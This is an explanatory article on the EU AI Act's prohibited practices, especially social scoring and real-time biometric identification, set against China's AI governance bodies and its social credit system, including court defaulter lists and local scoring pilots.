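# The EU AI Act's banned practices, including social scoring and mass biometric surveillance, compared with Chinese AI governance

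## What the AI Act bans, and who makes AI rules in China

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It was signed on 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act sets conditions under which companies and public bodies may sell or use AI, but Article 5 bans a few practices, subject only to exceptions in the article itself. The banned practices include most live facial recognition by police and social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or characteristics in ways that lead to unfair treatment. Commentators often present these two bans as a rejection of what the Chinese state does at home. Whether they are right depends on what the bans cover, whom they bind, and who writes the corresponding rules in China.

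### The four risk tiers

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the European Commission's interpretation of Article 5, describes four tiers. The top tier, unacceptable risk, covers the practices that Article 5 prohibits. High-risk systems are lawful but carry substantial duties. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* web page include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. For systems with a transparency risk, the main duty is disclosure, such as labelling synthetic images. All other systems count as minimal risk, and the Act imposes no duties on them but encourages companies to sign voluntary codes of conduct.

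Anyone may sell or use a high-risk system that meets the Act's requirements, which include risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. Meeting such requirements does not make a prohibited practice lawful. A company or authority can argue only that its practice falls outside the wording of the ban or within one of the exceptions.

Definitions therefore matter a great deal, because similar technology can be banned in one use and high-risk in another. Emotion recognition is generally banned when an employer uses it on staff, but the Commission also lists it among the high-risk uses. Remote biometric identification (RBI) identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. Police may not use it live in public places except in a few situations, while other uses fall mainly under the high-risk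 rules. A bank's creditworthiness scoring is high-risk, but a score that harms people in unrelated parts of their lives may be social scoring, which is banned.

According to the European Commission, prohibited practices violate fundamental rights and EU values "by their inherent nature". The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems are instead based on how severe and how probable a possible harm is. This difference also affects how the rules can change. The Commission can itself add, modify or remove uses in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, if certain conditions are met, but only new legislation can alter the bans in Article 5.

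The Commission must review both lists every year. When it consulted the member states for its first report, most of those present at the relevant meeting saw no need to change Article 5, largely because they had almost no practical experience of the bans. The Commission sent that report to the Parliament and the Council on 20 May 2026. Seven weeks later the two institutions added two bans anyway, through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended several parts of the AI Act. According to the recitals of the official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they did so because AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, had come into widespread use since the Act's adoption.

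The Digital Omnibus on AI also postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already fall under EU safety law. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will come under the duties only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. So in December 2026, a practice that narrowly escapes a ban is not yet subject to the high-risk duties. Other EU law still applies to it, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs when and how organisations may collect and use personal data. The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact.

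### The ten bans

Article 5(1) contains ten bans, in points (a) to (h) plus two later insertions, (ba) and (bb). The original eight have applied since 2 February 2025, six months after the Act entered into force. The insertions took effect on 2 December 2026.

| Point | Prohibited practice | What the ban covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Harmful manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
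| (b) | Exploitation of vulnerabilities | Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation to distort behaviour, with the same threshold of harm | 2 February 2025 |
| (ba) | Sexual deepfakes | Generating or altering realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without explicit consent | 2 December 2026 |
| (bb) | Child sexual abuse material | Generating or altering such material, unless a defence under national law applies | 2 December 2026 |
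| (c) | Social scoring | Scoring people over time by behaviour or characteristics, where this leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | 2 February 2025 |
| (d) | Individual crime prediction | Assessing the risk that a person will offend, solely from profiling or personality traits | 2 February 2025 |
| (e) | Face scraping | Building or expanding facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage | 2 February 2025 |
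| (f) | Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| (g) | Biometric categorisation | Using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | 2 February 2025 |
| (h) | Real-time RBI by police | Live identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, outside three groups of exceptions | 2 February 2025 |

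The European Commission counts nine bans on its website, because it treats (ba) and (bb) as one. The difference has no legal effect.

Some of the short names in the table sound broader than the bans they describe. Article 5 forbids AI systems that predict crime only if they judge an individual solely on profiling or personality traits, and it forbids manipulation only if it is likely to do significant harm. How strictly to read these conditions is still uncertain. The Commission Guidelines offer many worked examples, but the European Commission calls them only indicative and says that each case needs its own assessment. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

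### Selling, supplying and using

Article 5 applies to three acts: placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service, and using it.

Placing on the market means making a system available in the Union for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. This applies whether or not the customer pays, and whether the system arrives as a download, as part of a physical product or through an online interface. In the European Commission's example, a developer outside the Union places a remote biometric identification system on the market by first offering it in a single member state.

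A system can also enter use without a general offer to customers. The Act calls this "putting into service", which includes supplying a system to someone for first use and building one for one's own use. In one of the Commission's examples, a public authority develops and deploys its own scoring system to predict fraud among people who receive household allowances. Although it sells nothing, the authority has put a system into service and has to check it against Article 5, as any vendor would.

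The Act does not define "use", but the Commission reads the word broadly. It includes deploying the system at any point after it has reached the market or entered service, and integrating it into a larger process. It also includes misuse, even if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. An employer that uses a general-purpose tool to infer its staff's emotions breaks the ban even if the supplier's terms of use forbid this.

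The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider is a person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Providers are responsible for what they supply and deployers for how they use it, though the Commission says the exact division should depend on who is best placed to prevent the harm. When a police force uses a system, the deployer is the force, not the individual officers who follow its procedures. A force that builds and uses its own system is both provider and deployer.

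The Act covers providers "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union", as reproduced in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A Chinese manufacturer that sells a facial recognition system in France therefore has the same obligations as a French competitor. The Act also covers deployers outside the Union if the output of their system is used inside it.

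Point (h), on live identification by police, differs from this general scheme because it prohibits only use. A company can sell a real-time RBI system in Europe without breaching point (h), so the ban does not stop trade in the technology. A police force breaches it by running the system in a public place outside the exceptions, and the force is responsible for the breach. The legislature may have had little choice, since police can use the same equipment lawfully under the exceptions.

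For the two newest bans, the AI Act itself divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider is liable if its system is intended to produce the forbidden material, or if the system can readily and repeatably be made to produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer is liable only if it uses a system in order to produce the material. The original eight bans have no equivalent paragraph, which leaves more to the Guidelines and eventually to the courts.

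Fines back all ten bans, but systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes lie outside the Act.

### Who makes AI rules in China

In China the Communist Party stands above the state bodies that issue rules. According to the policy analyst Matt Sheehan in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, real political power lies with the Party, which acts through its own high-level commissions and through Party committees inside state organisations. The State Council, China's cabinet, publishes the major development plans, including a national AI plan in 2017 and the "AI+" programme for spreading AI through the economy in 2025. Bodies one level below it issue almost all the regulations. The most important of these rule-makers is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services and AI, which is also the office of a Party commission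 and so belongs to both the Party and the state. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy among the ministries. The leadership apparently gave it that task after the release of ChatGPT but never announced it, and Sheehan cautions that outsiders cannot tell how well the coordination works. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, handles AI-enabled fraud, deepfake offences and other criminal misuse, often together with the CAC.

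As of December 2026, China has no general AI law for these bodies to administer. General laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information apply to AI, and regulators have added measures for particular technologies as they appeared. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work toward a single AI law, as DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) recounts, and the National People's Congress, the legislature, included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026. Scholars have circulated drafts, but Legal 500 found no official one. On 3 November 2026 an NDRC official promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which also reported that no unified national law yet existed. The legislature's Standing Committee closed a session three days later. Xinhua's *China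 passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists new laws on other subjects, but the only AI item it names is the ratification of an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. With no official draft published, a general AI law does not look imminent.

Chinese rules are hard to compare with Article 5 because they are not set out in a single text and because they don't cover the same parties. The AI Act's definitions of provider and deployer include ministries and police forces as well as companies, so one law restrains both, at least in part. The Chinese measures that Legal 500 describes deal mostly with companies and other organisations that offer AI services to the public. A government can regulate companies strictly without restricting itself, so evidence about the limits on one is poor evidence about the limits on the other. The comparison therefore has to cover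 what the state may do with AI separately from what companies must do.

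## Social scoring: what Article 5 forbids and what it allows

Article 5(1)(c) bans social scoring by both public authorities and private companies. European politicians presented the ban as an answer to China's social credit system, but scoring is also routine in Europe, where banks score borrowers, insurers score drivers and welfare offices score claimants. Much of this is lawful. The ban's scope depends on how authorities and courts interpret a few of its terms.

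The European Commission divides the provision into three conditions, all of which must hold. Someone must supply or use an AI system. The system must evaluate or classify people "over a certain period of time" by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The score must lead to detrimental or unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour, or that occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.

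### What counts as a social score

A score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Evaluation implies a judgement about a person, while classification can simply mean sorting people by age, sex or height. The Commission links evaluation to profiling, the GDPR's term for automated processing that assesses or predicts things like a person's health, reliability or performance at work.

The ban's time requirement excludes a one-off rating based on data from a single, very specific situation. The Commission looks at the period the data cover, not how often the software runs, so a single calculation from several years of records would probably meet the requirement.

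The Commission interprets "social behaviour" very broadly, including volunteering, attending cultural events, paying debts and obeying traffic rules. Its list of personal characteristics includes income, address, health and the type of car a person drives, whether someone entered these facts or the system inferred or predicted them. The legal scholar Nathan Genicot argues in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* (2025) that it is hard to think of an AI-based score of an individual that would not fit this definition, and the Commission's lists support that conclusion. A bank's credit score fits as easily as a rating of someone's morals, so whether a score is lawful has to depend on how people use it.

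The ban applies fully to companies that score people, but mostly not to the scoring of companies. Article 5(1)(c) does not prevent an authority from rating a firm, even if the rating affects some individuals indirectly. However, the Commission considers a collective score to be covered by the ban if it is built from ratings of individual people, such as a school's students or a company's employees, and directly affects them.

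### From the score to the treatment

The ban applies only if the bad treatment results from the score, but the score need not be the only cause. An authority therefore cannot escape the ban just by having an official sign off on the result. The Commission says that a practice combining AI output with human assessment is covered if the AI-generated score plays "a sufficiently important role" in the final decision, but it gives no threshold. A provider can also breach the ban before any harm occurs, by selling a system capable of causing it.

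Unfavourable treatment is easier to prove than detrimental treatment because it requires only that a person fares worse than others, for example by being selected for an extra inspection because of a fraud score. Detrimental treatment requires actual harm. Rewards can also count, because moving some people up a housing list moves others down. But the Commission accepts an online shop giving faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods, since everyone else keeps the standard procedure.

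To judge whether data come from an unrelated context, the Commission asks whether they have an apparent connection to the purpose of the evaluation. In one of its examples, a public labour agency scores unemployed people to decide who should receive support. The agency may consider age and education, but breaches the ban if it also uses marital status, chronic illness or addiction. In another, a tax authority chooses returns for inspection partly by taxpayers' social habits and internet connections.

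The proportionality test compares the severity of the treatment with the gravity of the behaviour. The Commission describes an agency that scores families to find children at risk and removes some children whose parents have only missed the occasional doctor's appointment or received traffic fines. Such a system is unlawful even if its purpose is legitimate and specific. Genicot points out that a score that serves one purpose in one context can still be unlawful if the consequences are excessive.

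Under the Commission's Guidelines, the provider and the deployer of a scoring system must each show that the practice is legitimate if a market surveillance authority, the national enforcement body, checks the system. The Commission expects them to explain how the system works, which data it uses and where the data come from, and to show that any bad treatment is justified and proportionate. This burden of proof could decide many cases, because people rarely know how an organisation has scored them. However, a court might not adopt it, because the Guidelines are non-binding and the wording of Article 5(1)(c) does not include it.

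### The late library book and the speeding driver

Two of the Commission's examples show how the conditions work together. In the one it considers unlawful, a municipality scores how trustworthy its residents are and blacklists those with low scores. Residents' scores fall if they volunteer too little, return library books late, leave rubbish out on the wrong day or delay paying local taxes. In the one it considers lawful, a car insurer offers a tariff based on data from a device in the car and raises the premium of a policyholder who speeds.

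| Condition | Municipality | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Use of an AI system | Yes | Yes, assuming that AI turns the driving data into a risk score |
| Evaluation or classification | Yes: it rates residents' trustworthiness | Yes: it rates how risky a driver is |
| Over a certain period of time | Yes: the records build up over months or years | Yes, if the device records many journeys |
| Social behaviour or personal characteristics | Yes: volunteering, library use, rubbish, taxes | Yes: obeying traffic rules is social behaviour |
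| Score leads to bad treatment | Yes: loss of benefits, other penalties, closer surveillance | Yes: a higher premium |
| Unrelated context | Probably: library records affect access to benefits | No: driving data determine the price of driving risk |
| Unjustified or disproportionate | Yes: severe penalties for trivial lapses | No, if the increase is proportionate to the risky driving |
| Result | Prohibited | Allowed |

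The insurer meets every condition of the ban except the last two, because its data are relevant to the purpose and its surcharge is proportionate to the risk. If it sold the same driving score to employers who used it to reject applicants, the score would be used in an unrelated context, and the practice would probably be unlawful. A very large surcharge for one minor lapse could fail the proportionality test. A municipal library may stop lending to people with overdue books, because it would be using library data for a library decision and the penalty would be mild. The municipality's mistake is to combine many small lapses into a general rating and attach serious penalties to it.

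The Commission also gives a closer parallel from insurance. A life insurer breaches the ban if it obtains spending data from a bank that are irrelevant to eligibility for life insurance, and an AI system uses them to recommend refusals or higher premiums. Both insurers are private companies pricing risk, but they differ in where their data come from.

### Credit scores, fraud checks and user ratings

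Credit scoring is the most common practice that resembles social scoring, and the leading European case on it concerns SCHUFA, a private German company that tells businesses how likely people are to pay. SCHUFA groups people with similar characteristics and predicts that each person will behave as the group has. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. As Genicot recounts in *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in general terms. It kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

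The case concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, which in principle prohibits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) that a score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU also reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the bank generally would not know how it was calculated. A score that lenders draw strongly on is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

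The judgment predates the adoption of the AI Act, but the Commission draws on it to conclude that a credit score can be an "evaluation" under Article 5(1)(c). The Commission also concludes from it that an organisation can breach the ban by acting on a score that someone else produced.

Ordinary credit scoring is still lawful. The Commission places it outside the ban if the score is based on a customer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and the lender complies with consumer protection law. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive limits creditworthiness assessments to relevant and accurate information of this kind. It forbids lenders from taking data from social networks or using special categories of personal data, such as health or religion. By contrast, a credit agency that judges applicants for a housing loan by unrelated personal characteristics engages in social scoring.

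Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, distinguishes credit scoring from social scoring in much the same way. Credit scoring analyses financial flows, whereas social scoring uses personal or behavioural data from several contexts that appear unrelated to the decision. Górski adds that researchers have tried credit algorithms that analyse social networks, and that seemingly neutral data can act as a proxy for race or gender. A lender can thus move closer to the banned practice by adding data sources, even without intending to judge anyone's character.

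A score produced for one purpose can also become a social score when it is reused for another. Genicot reports that landlords, employers and car insurers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom have consulted credit scores that agencies first produced for banks. She argues that if an employer in the EU rejected applicants because of their SCHUFA scores, those scores could become social scores, whatever SCHUFA had intended. This follows from the text of Article 5, which refers to the treatment a score leads to and not to why someone created it.

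Lenders whose practices fall outside the ban still face both the GDPR and the AI Act's coming high-risk duties. In *Unfit for purpose?* (2025), Arnal criticises these two sets of requirements as overlapping and sometimes conflicting.

The same reasoning applies to fraud detection as to credit scoring. A company may score customers by their transactions and their history with the service if the consequences are proportionate. A welfare agency may use lawfully collected data relevant to the benefit. In the Commission's example, the agency breaches the ban by treating a spouse's nationality, an internet connection or behaviour on social platforms as signs of fraud.

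User ratings are easier to distinguish from social scoring. When passengers give a driver stars, the platform only averages human opinions, which doesn't require AI. The Commission warns that this changes if the platform combines the ratings with other information and has an AI system evaluate the driver. The ban can then apply, but only if the resulting treatment of the driver also fails one of the two tests.

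### Would the ban have caught the Dutch systems?

The strongest European evidence of harm from scoring comes from welfare systems. In October 2023, during negotiations on the AI Act, Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Ban Social Scoring* called for stronger wording. It cited investigations in France, the Netherlands, Austria, Poland and Ireland, which found that scoring systems disrupted people's access to social security and profiled them using stereotypes about poverty.

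The best-known case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority pursued families over suspected fraud. The Commission cites a 2017 report on the authority's disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families in one investigation. The scandal also affected people outside that investigation.

One of the Commission's examples of unlawful scoring closely resembles the scandal. In it, a tax authority profiles recipients of child benefits by criteria such as low income and dual nationality, and assigns suspects to categories such as "deliberate intent/gross negligence". It then inspects their files, in many cases stops their childcare benefit and demands repayment, and denies them the usual arrangements for paying off debt. Many families end up in severe financial hardship. The Commission considers that this fails both the context test and the proportionality test.

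So the ban would probably have covered the Dutch risk scoring if the software counted as an AI system and the score played an important role in what happened to each family. Older or simpler tools may not count as AI systems. Genicot notes that many scores do not use AI and that the Act's definition of an AI system narrows the ban further. Article 5(1)(c) would also not apply if officials would have demanded the same repayment without the score, because the score would not have caused the harm.

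The same uncertainty applies to a related Dutch system, the FSV, in which the tax authority recorded signals of possible fraud from its own files, other public bodies and third parties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the Dutch data protection authority found the processing unlawful because it lacked a legal basis and a sufficiently defined purpose. Such a register can do great damage without any AI, and in that case data protection law is more useful than the AI Act.

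The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to detect fraud with social benefits, allowances and taxes. The system linked data from many government agencies and generated reports on people who might pose a fraud risk. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). According to *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, an academic analysis of the case, the court found too little transparency and too few safeguards.

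Article 5(1)(c) sets different tests. A SyRI report would count as an evaluation, and a resulting inspection would count as unfavourable treatment. It is harder to say whether data from, say, a housing or employment agency are "unrelated" to a check for benefit fraud. The government would have argued that they were relevant. SyRI also had a specific purpose and a basis in statute, so the government could have cited Recital 31 of the AI Act, which says that the ban should not affect lawful evaluations "carried out for a specific purpose". The Commission says that national law must itself comply with EU law, but applying that condition would have returned the court to questions of privacy and proportionality much like those it decided in 2020.

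The ban might therefore have changed the conduct of the SyRI case more than its outcome. If the Commission is right about the burden of proof, the government would have had to disclose the types and sources of its data or lose the case. It could not have relied on secrecy, which was one of the court's objections.

Existing law had also stopped other European systems. The Commission mentions, alongside its labour agency example, that Poland abandoned a tool for profiling the unemployed after it was found unconstitutional. For such cases, Article 5(1)(c) adds liability for the companies that supply these systems and makes it possible to act before anyone has suffered harm.

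### The two refugee camps

The Commission's examples are least consistent on refugees. In one, a migration authority uses a partly automated surveillance system with cameras and motion sensors in refugee camps to evaluate whether particular people are likely to abscond. The Commission says the ban may apply if the data cover a period of time and the other conditions hold. In another, AI systems use data from refugee camps, such as how well people comply with rules, for decisions about resettlement or employment. The Commission says these data are relevant, so the ban does not affect the systems as long as the authorities follow migration law procedures that ensure justified and proportionate treatment.

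The two statements do not formally contradict each other, because the surveillance example appears in the discussion of time and leaves the other conditions open, whereas the resettlement example assumes that the treatment is fair. Yet one would expect the opposite emphasis, since using obedience in a camp to decide whether someone gets a job applies the data to another part of life, while watching how people move around a camp to predict whether they will leave it keeps the data close to the purpose.

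The Commission does not explain why compliance in a camp is relevant to employment. That view is hard to reconcile with its labour agency example, in which it treats an addiction or a chronic illness as unrelated to support for finding a job, though either can plainly affect a person's ability to work. The Commission also lists resettlement among the areas where favouring some people can disadvantage others enough to trigger the ban. An authority that relied on the resettlement example alone would be taking a risk.

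### Are the tests too vague?

Critics made this complaint before the Act became law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, predicted that a similar test in the first draft would be difficult to apply. If a welfare office reads "context" narrowly, it may score people only on their dealings with public authorities. If it reads the word broadly, credit card records and welfare payments belong to the same context because both are flows of money. The final text does not specify which reading applies.

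Statistics cannot settle which data counts as "related". Some lenders now consider the time of day at which a person applies for a loan online, and they may well find that it predicts repayment. If prediction were enough to make data "related", a sufficiently large dataset could justify almost anything, and the context test would exclude very little. Otherwise, someone has to make a political judgement about which useful data society does not want lenders or officials to use, and the word "unrelated" gives little guidance on how to make it.

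Genicot identifies a different weakness in the proportionality test. Its wording suggests a system of punishments, in which the penalty must fit the offence, but most AI scores are predictions. A bank that marks down an applicant whose contacts include bad borrowers is making a prediction, not punishing the applicant for having those contacts. It would defend itself by saying that the model is statistically valid and that the contacts are only one factor among many. It is unclear how a court should weigh the "gravity" of having such contacts.

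The vagueness worries both those who want a strict ban and those who want a narrower one. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) Europe urged the Dutch data protection authority to keep the ban unambiguous and free of loopholes. *Extending AI Act's Ban on Social Scoring to the Private Sector Will Hurt Consumers* (Grady, 2023) opposes applying the ban to companies at all.

Genicot replies that the flexible wording makes the ban useful. A ban on a precisely defined Chinese-style scoring system would have covered something nobody in Europe was running. Open terms let courts examine the scores Europeans actually receive, and treat the same score as lawful in a bank but unlawful in a job interview. The CJEU took this approach in SCHUFA, where the score's legal character depended on how strongly the lender relied on it. Genicot also sees an advantage over Article 22 of the GDPR, because Article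 5(1)(c) has no exception for consent, contracts or national legislation.

This reply is persuasive about the ban's purpose but less so about its predictability. Genicot shared a draft of the article with the officials preparing the Guidelines and reports that they reproduced some of its statements, so the Commission's agreement with Genicot on several points is not independent confirmation. The ban is also not quite as free of exceptions as Genicot suggests, because Recital 31 protects lawful evaluations for a specific purpose. The courts have not yet supplied the missing detail, and in early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action over social scoring.

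For now, organisations face the least uncertainty where another law already lists the data they may use. The Consumer Credit Directive, for example, bars lenders from using social network data. A welfare office that wants to combine tax, housing and employment records will often have no such list, so it has to judge for itself which records a court would consider unrelated.

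## China's social credit system, tested against the European definition

China's social credit system is a collection of credit records, company ratings, blacklists and local schemes that the central bank, ministries, courts and cities run largely separately. It has no central score. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that specialises in China, counted 47 institutions that helped shape it and called it a "system of systems". Article 5(1)(c) bans a particular practice, so each component has to be tested separately.

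### What the system consists of

The oldest part of the system is financial. In the early 1990s Chinese officials wanted to make lending easier, especially in the countryside, where few people had a documented financial history. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, now runs a national database of loans and repayments that banks consult before they lend. A late payment can damage a person's record for years, but the central bank sometimes makes exceptions. Under a notice from the People's Bank of China (2025), *关于实施一次性信用修复政策有关安排的通知*, the database automatically stopped showing overdue debts from 2020 to 2025 of up to 10,000 yuan each (about $1,450) if the borrower repaid them by 31 March 2026.

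Most of the rest concerns companies. A guide by the law firm CMS, current to April 2026, describes separate ratings for separate fields. The tax authorities grade companies A, B, M, C or D, and customs sorts them into three classes. A company with good ratings gets faster approvals and easier access to loans and land, while one with poor ratings faces more inspections and fewer approvals. Foreign companies registered in China are rated on the same terms as Chinese ones.

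Agencies also publish blacklists of serious offenders. These lists are severe because of joint punishment, in which other agencies add their own restrictions once one agency has blacklisted someone. MERICS translates the Chinese leadership's principle as "Once proven untrustworthy, restrictions should apply everywhere". When an agency blacklists a company, the punishment can also apply to the company's legal representative and the staff directly responsible for the violation.

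According to Zhang (2026), in *今年以来1219户重大税收违法失信主体实现信用修复*, a company on the tax blacklist, for example, automatically drops to a D rating, which makes it harder to borrow, obtain licences and bid for contracts. Once it has paid the tax, surcharges and fines, and its name has been public for six months, it can ask for early removal. In the first nine months of 2026 the tax authorities removed 12,028 names. Only 1,219 of these came off early, after paying a combined 1.355 billion yuan, and the rest had reached the end of their term.

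The local pilots come closest to the popular image of the system. The best known is in Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, which Simina Mistreanu described in *Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory* (*Foreign Policy*, 2018). The city started each of its 740,000 adult residents with 1,000 points. Residents lost five points for a traffic ticket and gained 30 for a city-level award, for heroism or exemplary business. They could also earn points by volunteering or giving to charity. The total determined a grade from AAA down to D, and people at the top could hire public bicycles without a deposit and received a discount on winter heating.

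Few cities went that far, and those that did have mostly retreated. MERICS found that by 2021 cities had dropped points schemes that steered behaviour beyond what the law required, or had made them voluntary. The central authorities had banned punishments for low scores and minor offences, so participants risked only the loss of small rewards. MERICS compares these schemes to airline loyalty programmes. Only about 15 per cent of residents had activated an account in Hangzhou, 5 per cent in Xiamen and 1.5 per cent in Wuhu, and fewer used it regularly. Weihai, the larger city that administers Rongcheng, decided to leave jaywalking, red lights and parking fees out of its scoring. Suzhou planned to deduct points from people who played video games, but never carried out the plan.

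Sesame Credit, which foreign accounts often treat as the core of the system, is a private product. Ant Financial, an affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba, launched it in 2015 inside the Alipay payment app. Users who sign up receive a score between 350 and 950, based on their credit history, ability to pay, personal details, habits and contacts. A high score lets them, for example, rent things without a deposit. Early plans for the state system gave technology companies a role, but the government later excluded them because it feared side effects and a public backlash. According to MERICS, Sesame Credit became so widespread that it did much to create the belief that China has a single national score.

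### From an unpaid judgment to a refused ticket

The courts' defaulter list affects more individuals than any other blacklist. MERICS attributed 70 to 90 per cent of blacklistings in the 28 cities that the government chose as models for the system to this list. The Supreme People's Court governs the list through two sets of rules, one on the list itself (2013, revised in 2017) and one on restricting debtors' consumption (2010, revised in 2015).

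Suppose a shop owner loses a lawsuit over a supplier's bill of 50,000 yuan and ignores the judgment. The supplier asks the court to enforce it. The court sends the shop owner a notice with a deadline, orders her to declare her assets and warns her that she could be put on the list. It also searches for bank accounts and property in her name.

If she misses the deadline, the court can restrict her spending straight away. To put her on the defaulter list, it needs a further reason, such as that she can pay but refuses, or that she has hidden assets or failed to declare them. Being unable to pay is not in itself a ground. The court's president signs the decision, which must state the reasons.

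The court then enters her name in a national database that anyone can search, and it must restrict her consumption if it has not done so already. Chinese travellers book with their identity numbers, so the booking system blocks her from buying plane tickets. The rules also bar her from the fastest trains, whose numbers begin with G, and from first class on other high-speed trains, though she can still take a slower train. She may not stay in starred hotels, go on holiday, buy property or send her children to expensive private schools.

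Defaulters also face joint punishment under a memorandum that 44 central agencies and other bodies signed in 2016. The measures affect, among other things, civil service recruitment, senior company posts, government subsidies and public tenders.

The simplest way off the list is to pay, after which the court has three working days to remove her. It must also remove her if she fulfils a settlement, or if the supplier requests it and the court agrees. If enforcement has stalled, she comes off once at least two further searches have found no assets, although she still owes the money and the consumption order can continue. If she thinks the listing was wrong, she can ask the court to correct it. The court has 15 days to decide, and she can take a refusal to the next higher court. Most listings last two years, and the court can add one to three more in serious cases, but a person who can pay but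 refuses stays on the list until she pays.

Huanqiu's *最高法:保持对失信行为高压态势 去年追究拒不执行判决、裁定罪4461人* (2026) reports that, according to the Supreme People's Court, courts added 2.34 million entries to the list in 2025 and cleared 2.67 million through what officials call credit repair. Removals had exceeded additions for seven quarters in a row. These figures count entries, and one person can have several. The *Financial Times* put the number of people on the list at about 8.5 million in December 2023. If the 2025 figures are right, the list has probably shrunk since then, but not by much.

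The courts say 18.85 million debtors have paid or complied because of the pressure. The courts have an interest in reporting a high number, and it is hard to know how many of these people would have paid anyway. The *Economic Daily*'s *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026), a commentary in a state newspaper, credits the fall in listings to judges' greater care in separating debtors who will not pay from those who cannot. Debtors who will not pay can face criminal charges after being listed, and in 2025 the courts held 4,461 people criminally liable for refusing to carry out a judgment.

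### From the 2014 plan to the rules of 2026

The State Council published the founding document, the *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)*, in 2014. Officials and commentators had long complained that China was a "low trust" society, with tainted food, unpaid wages, counterfeit goods and fraudsters who moved to the next town and started again. To address this, the plan called for agencies to record violations under one permanent identification number per person or company and to share the records with each other. It covered government bodies, businesses, society and the courts. It did not propose a single score for each citizen, though many foreign reports gave 2020, the plan's end date, as the year one would appear.

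The plan left "credit" undefined, and local officials used the word for whatever they were trying to achieve. *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden University dissertation, attributes the system's unevenness to local experiments and competing bureaucratic interests. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some cities blacklisted people for not wearing a mask. Anqing blacklisted a resident who had posted a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected patient. Chinese media criticised several of the pandemic cases as arbitrary. In December 2020 the State Council issued guidance that narrowed the grounds for the most serious blacklistings.

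The NDRC and the central bank published a draft national social credit law, with 110 articles, on 14 November 2022. *Building China's Social Credit System* (Huld, 2022) explains that it would have given the system its first dedicated statute, with definitions and a list of permitted punishments. For individuals, these included limits on employment and consumption and a ban on leaving the country. An official action plan for 2024 and 2025, *2024—2025年社会信用体系建设行动计划*, called for faster work on the law. However, NPC Observer's tracking page, *Social Credit System Development Law*, still listed it as not enacted in January 2026, and CMS knew of no progress on the draft by April 2026. The law was also not among the bills for the legislature's August session, which the *People's Daily* (2026) listed in *全国人大常委会法工委通报拟审议的法律草案情况*.

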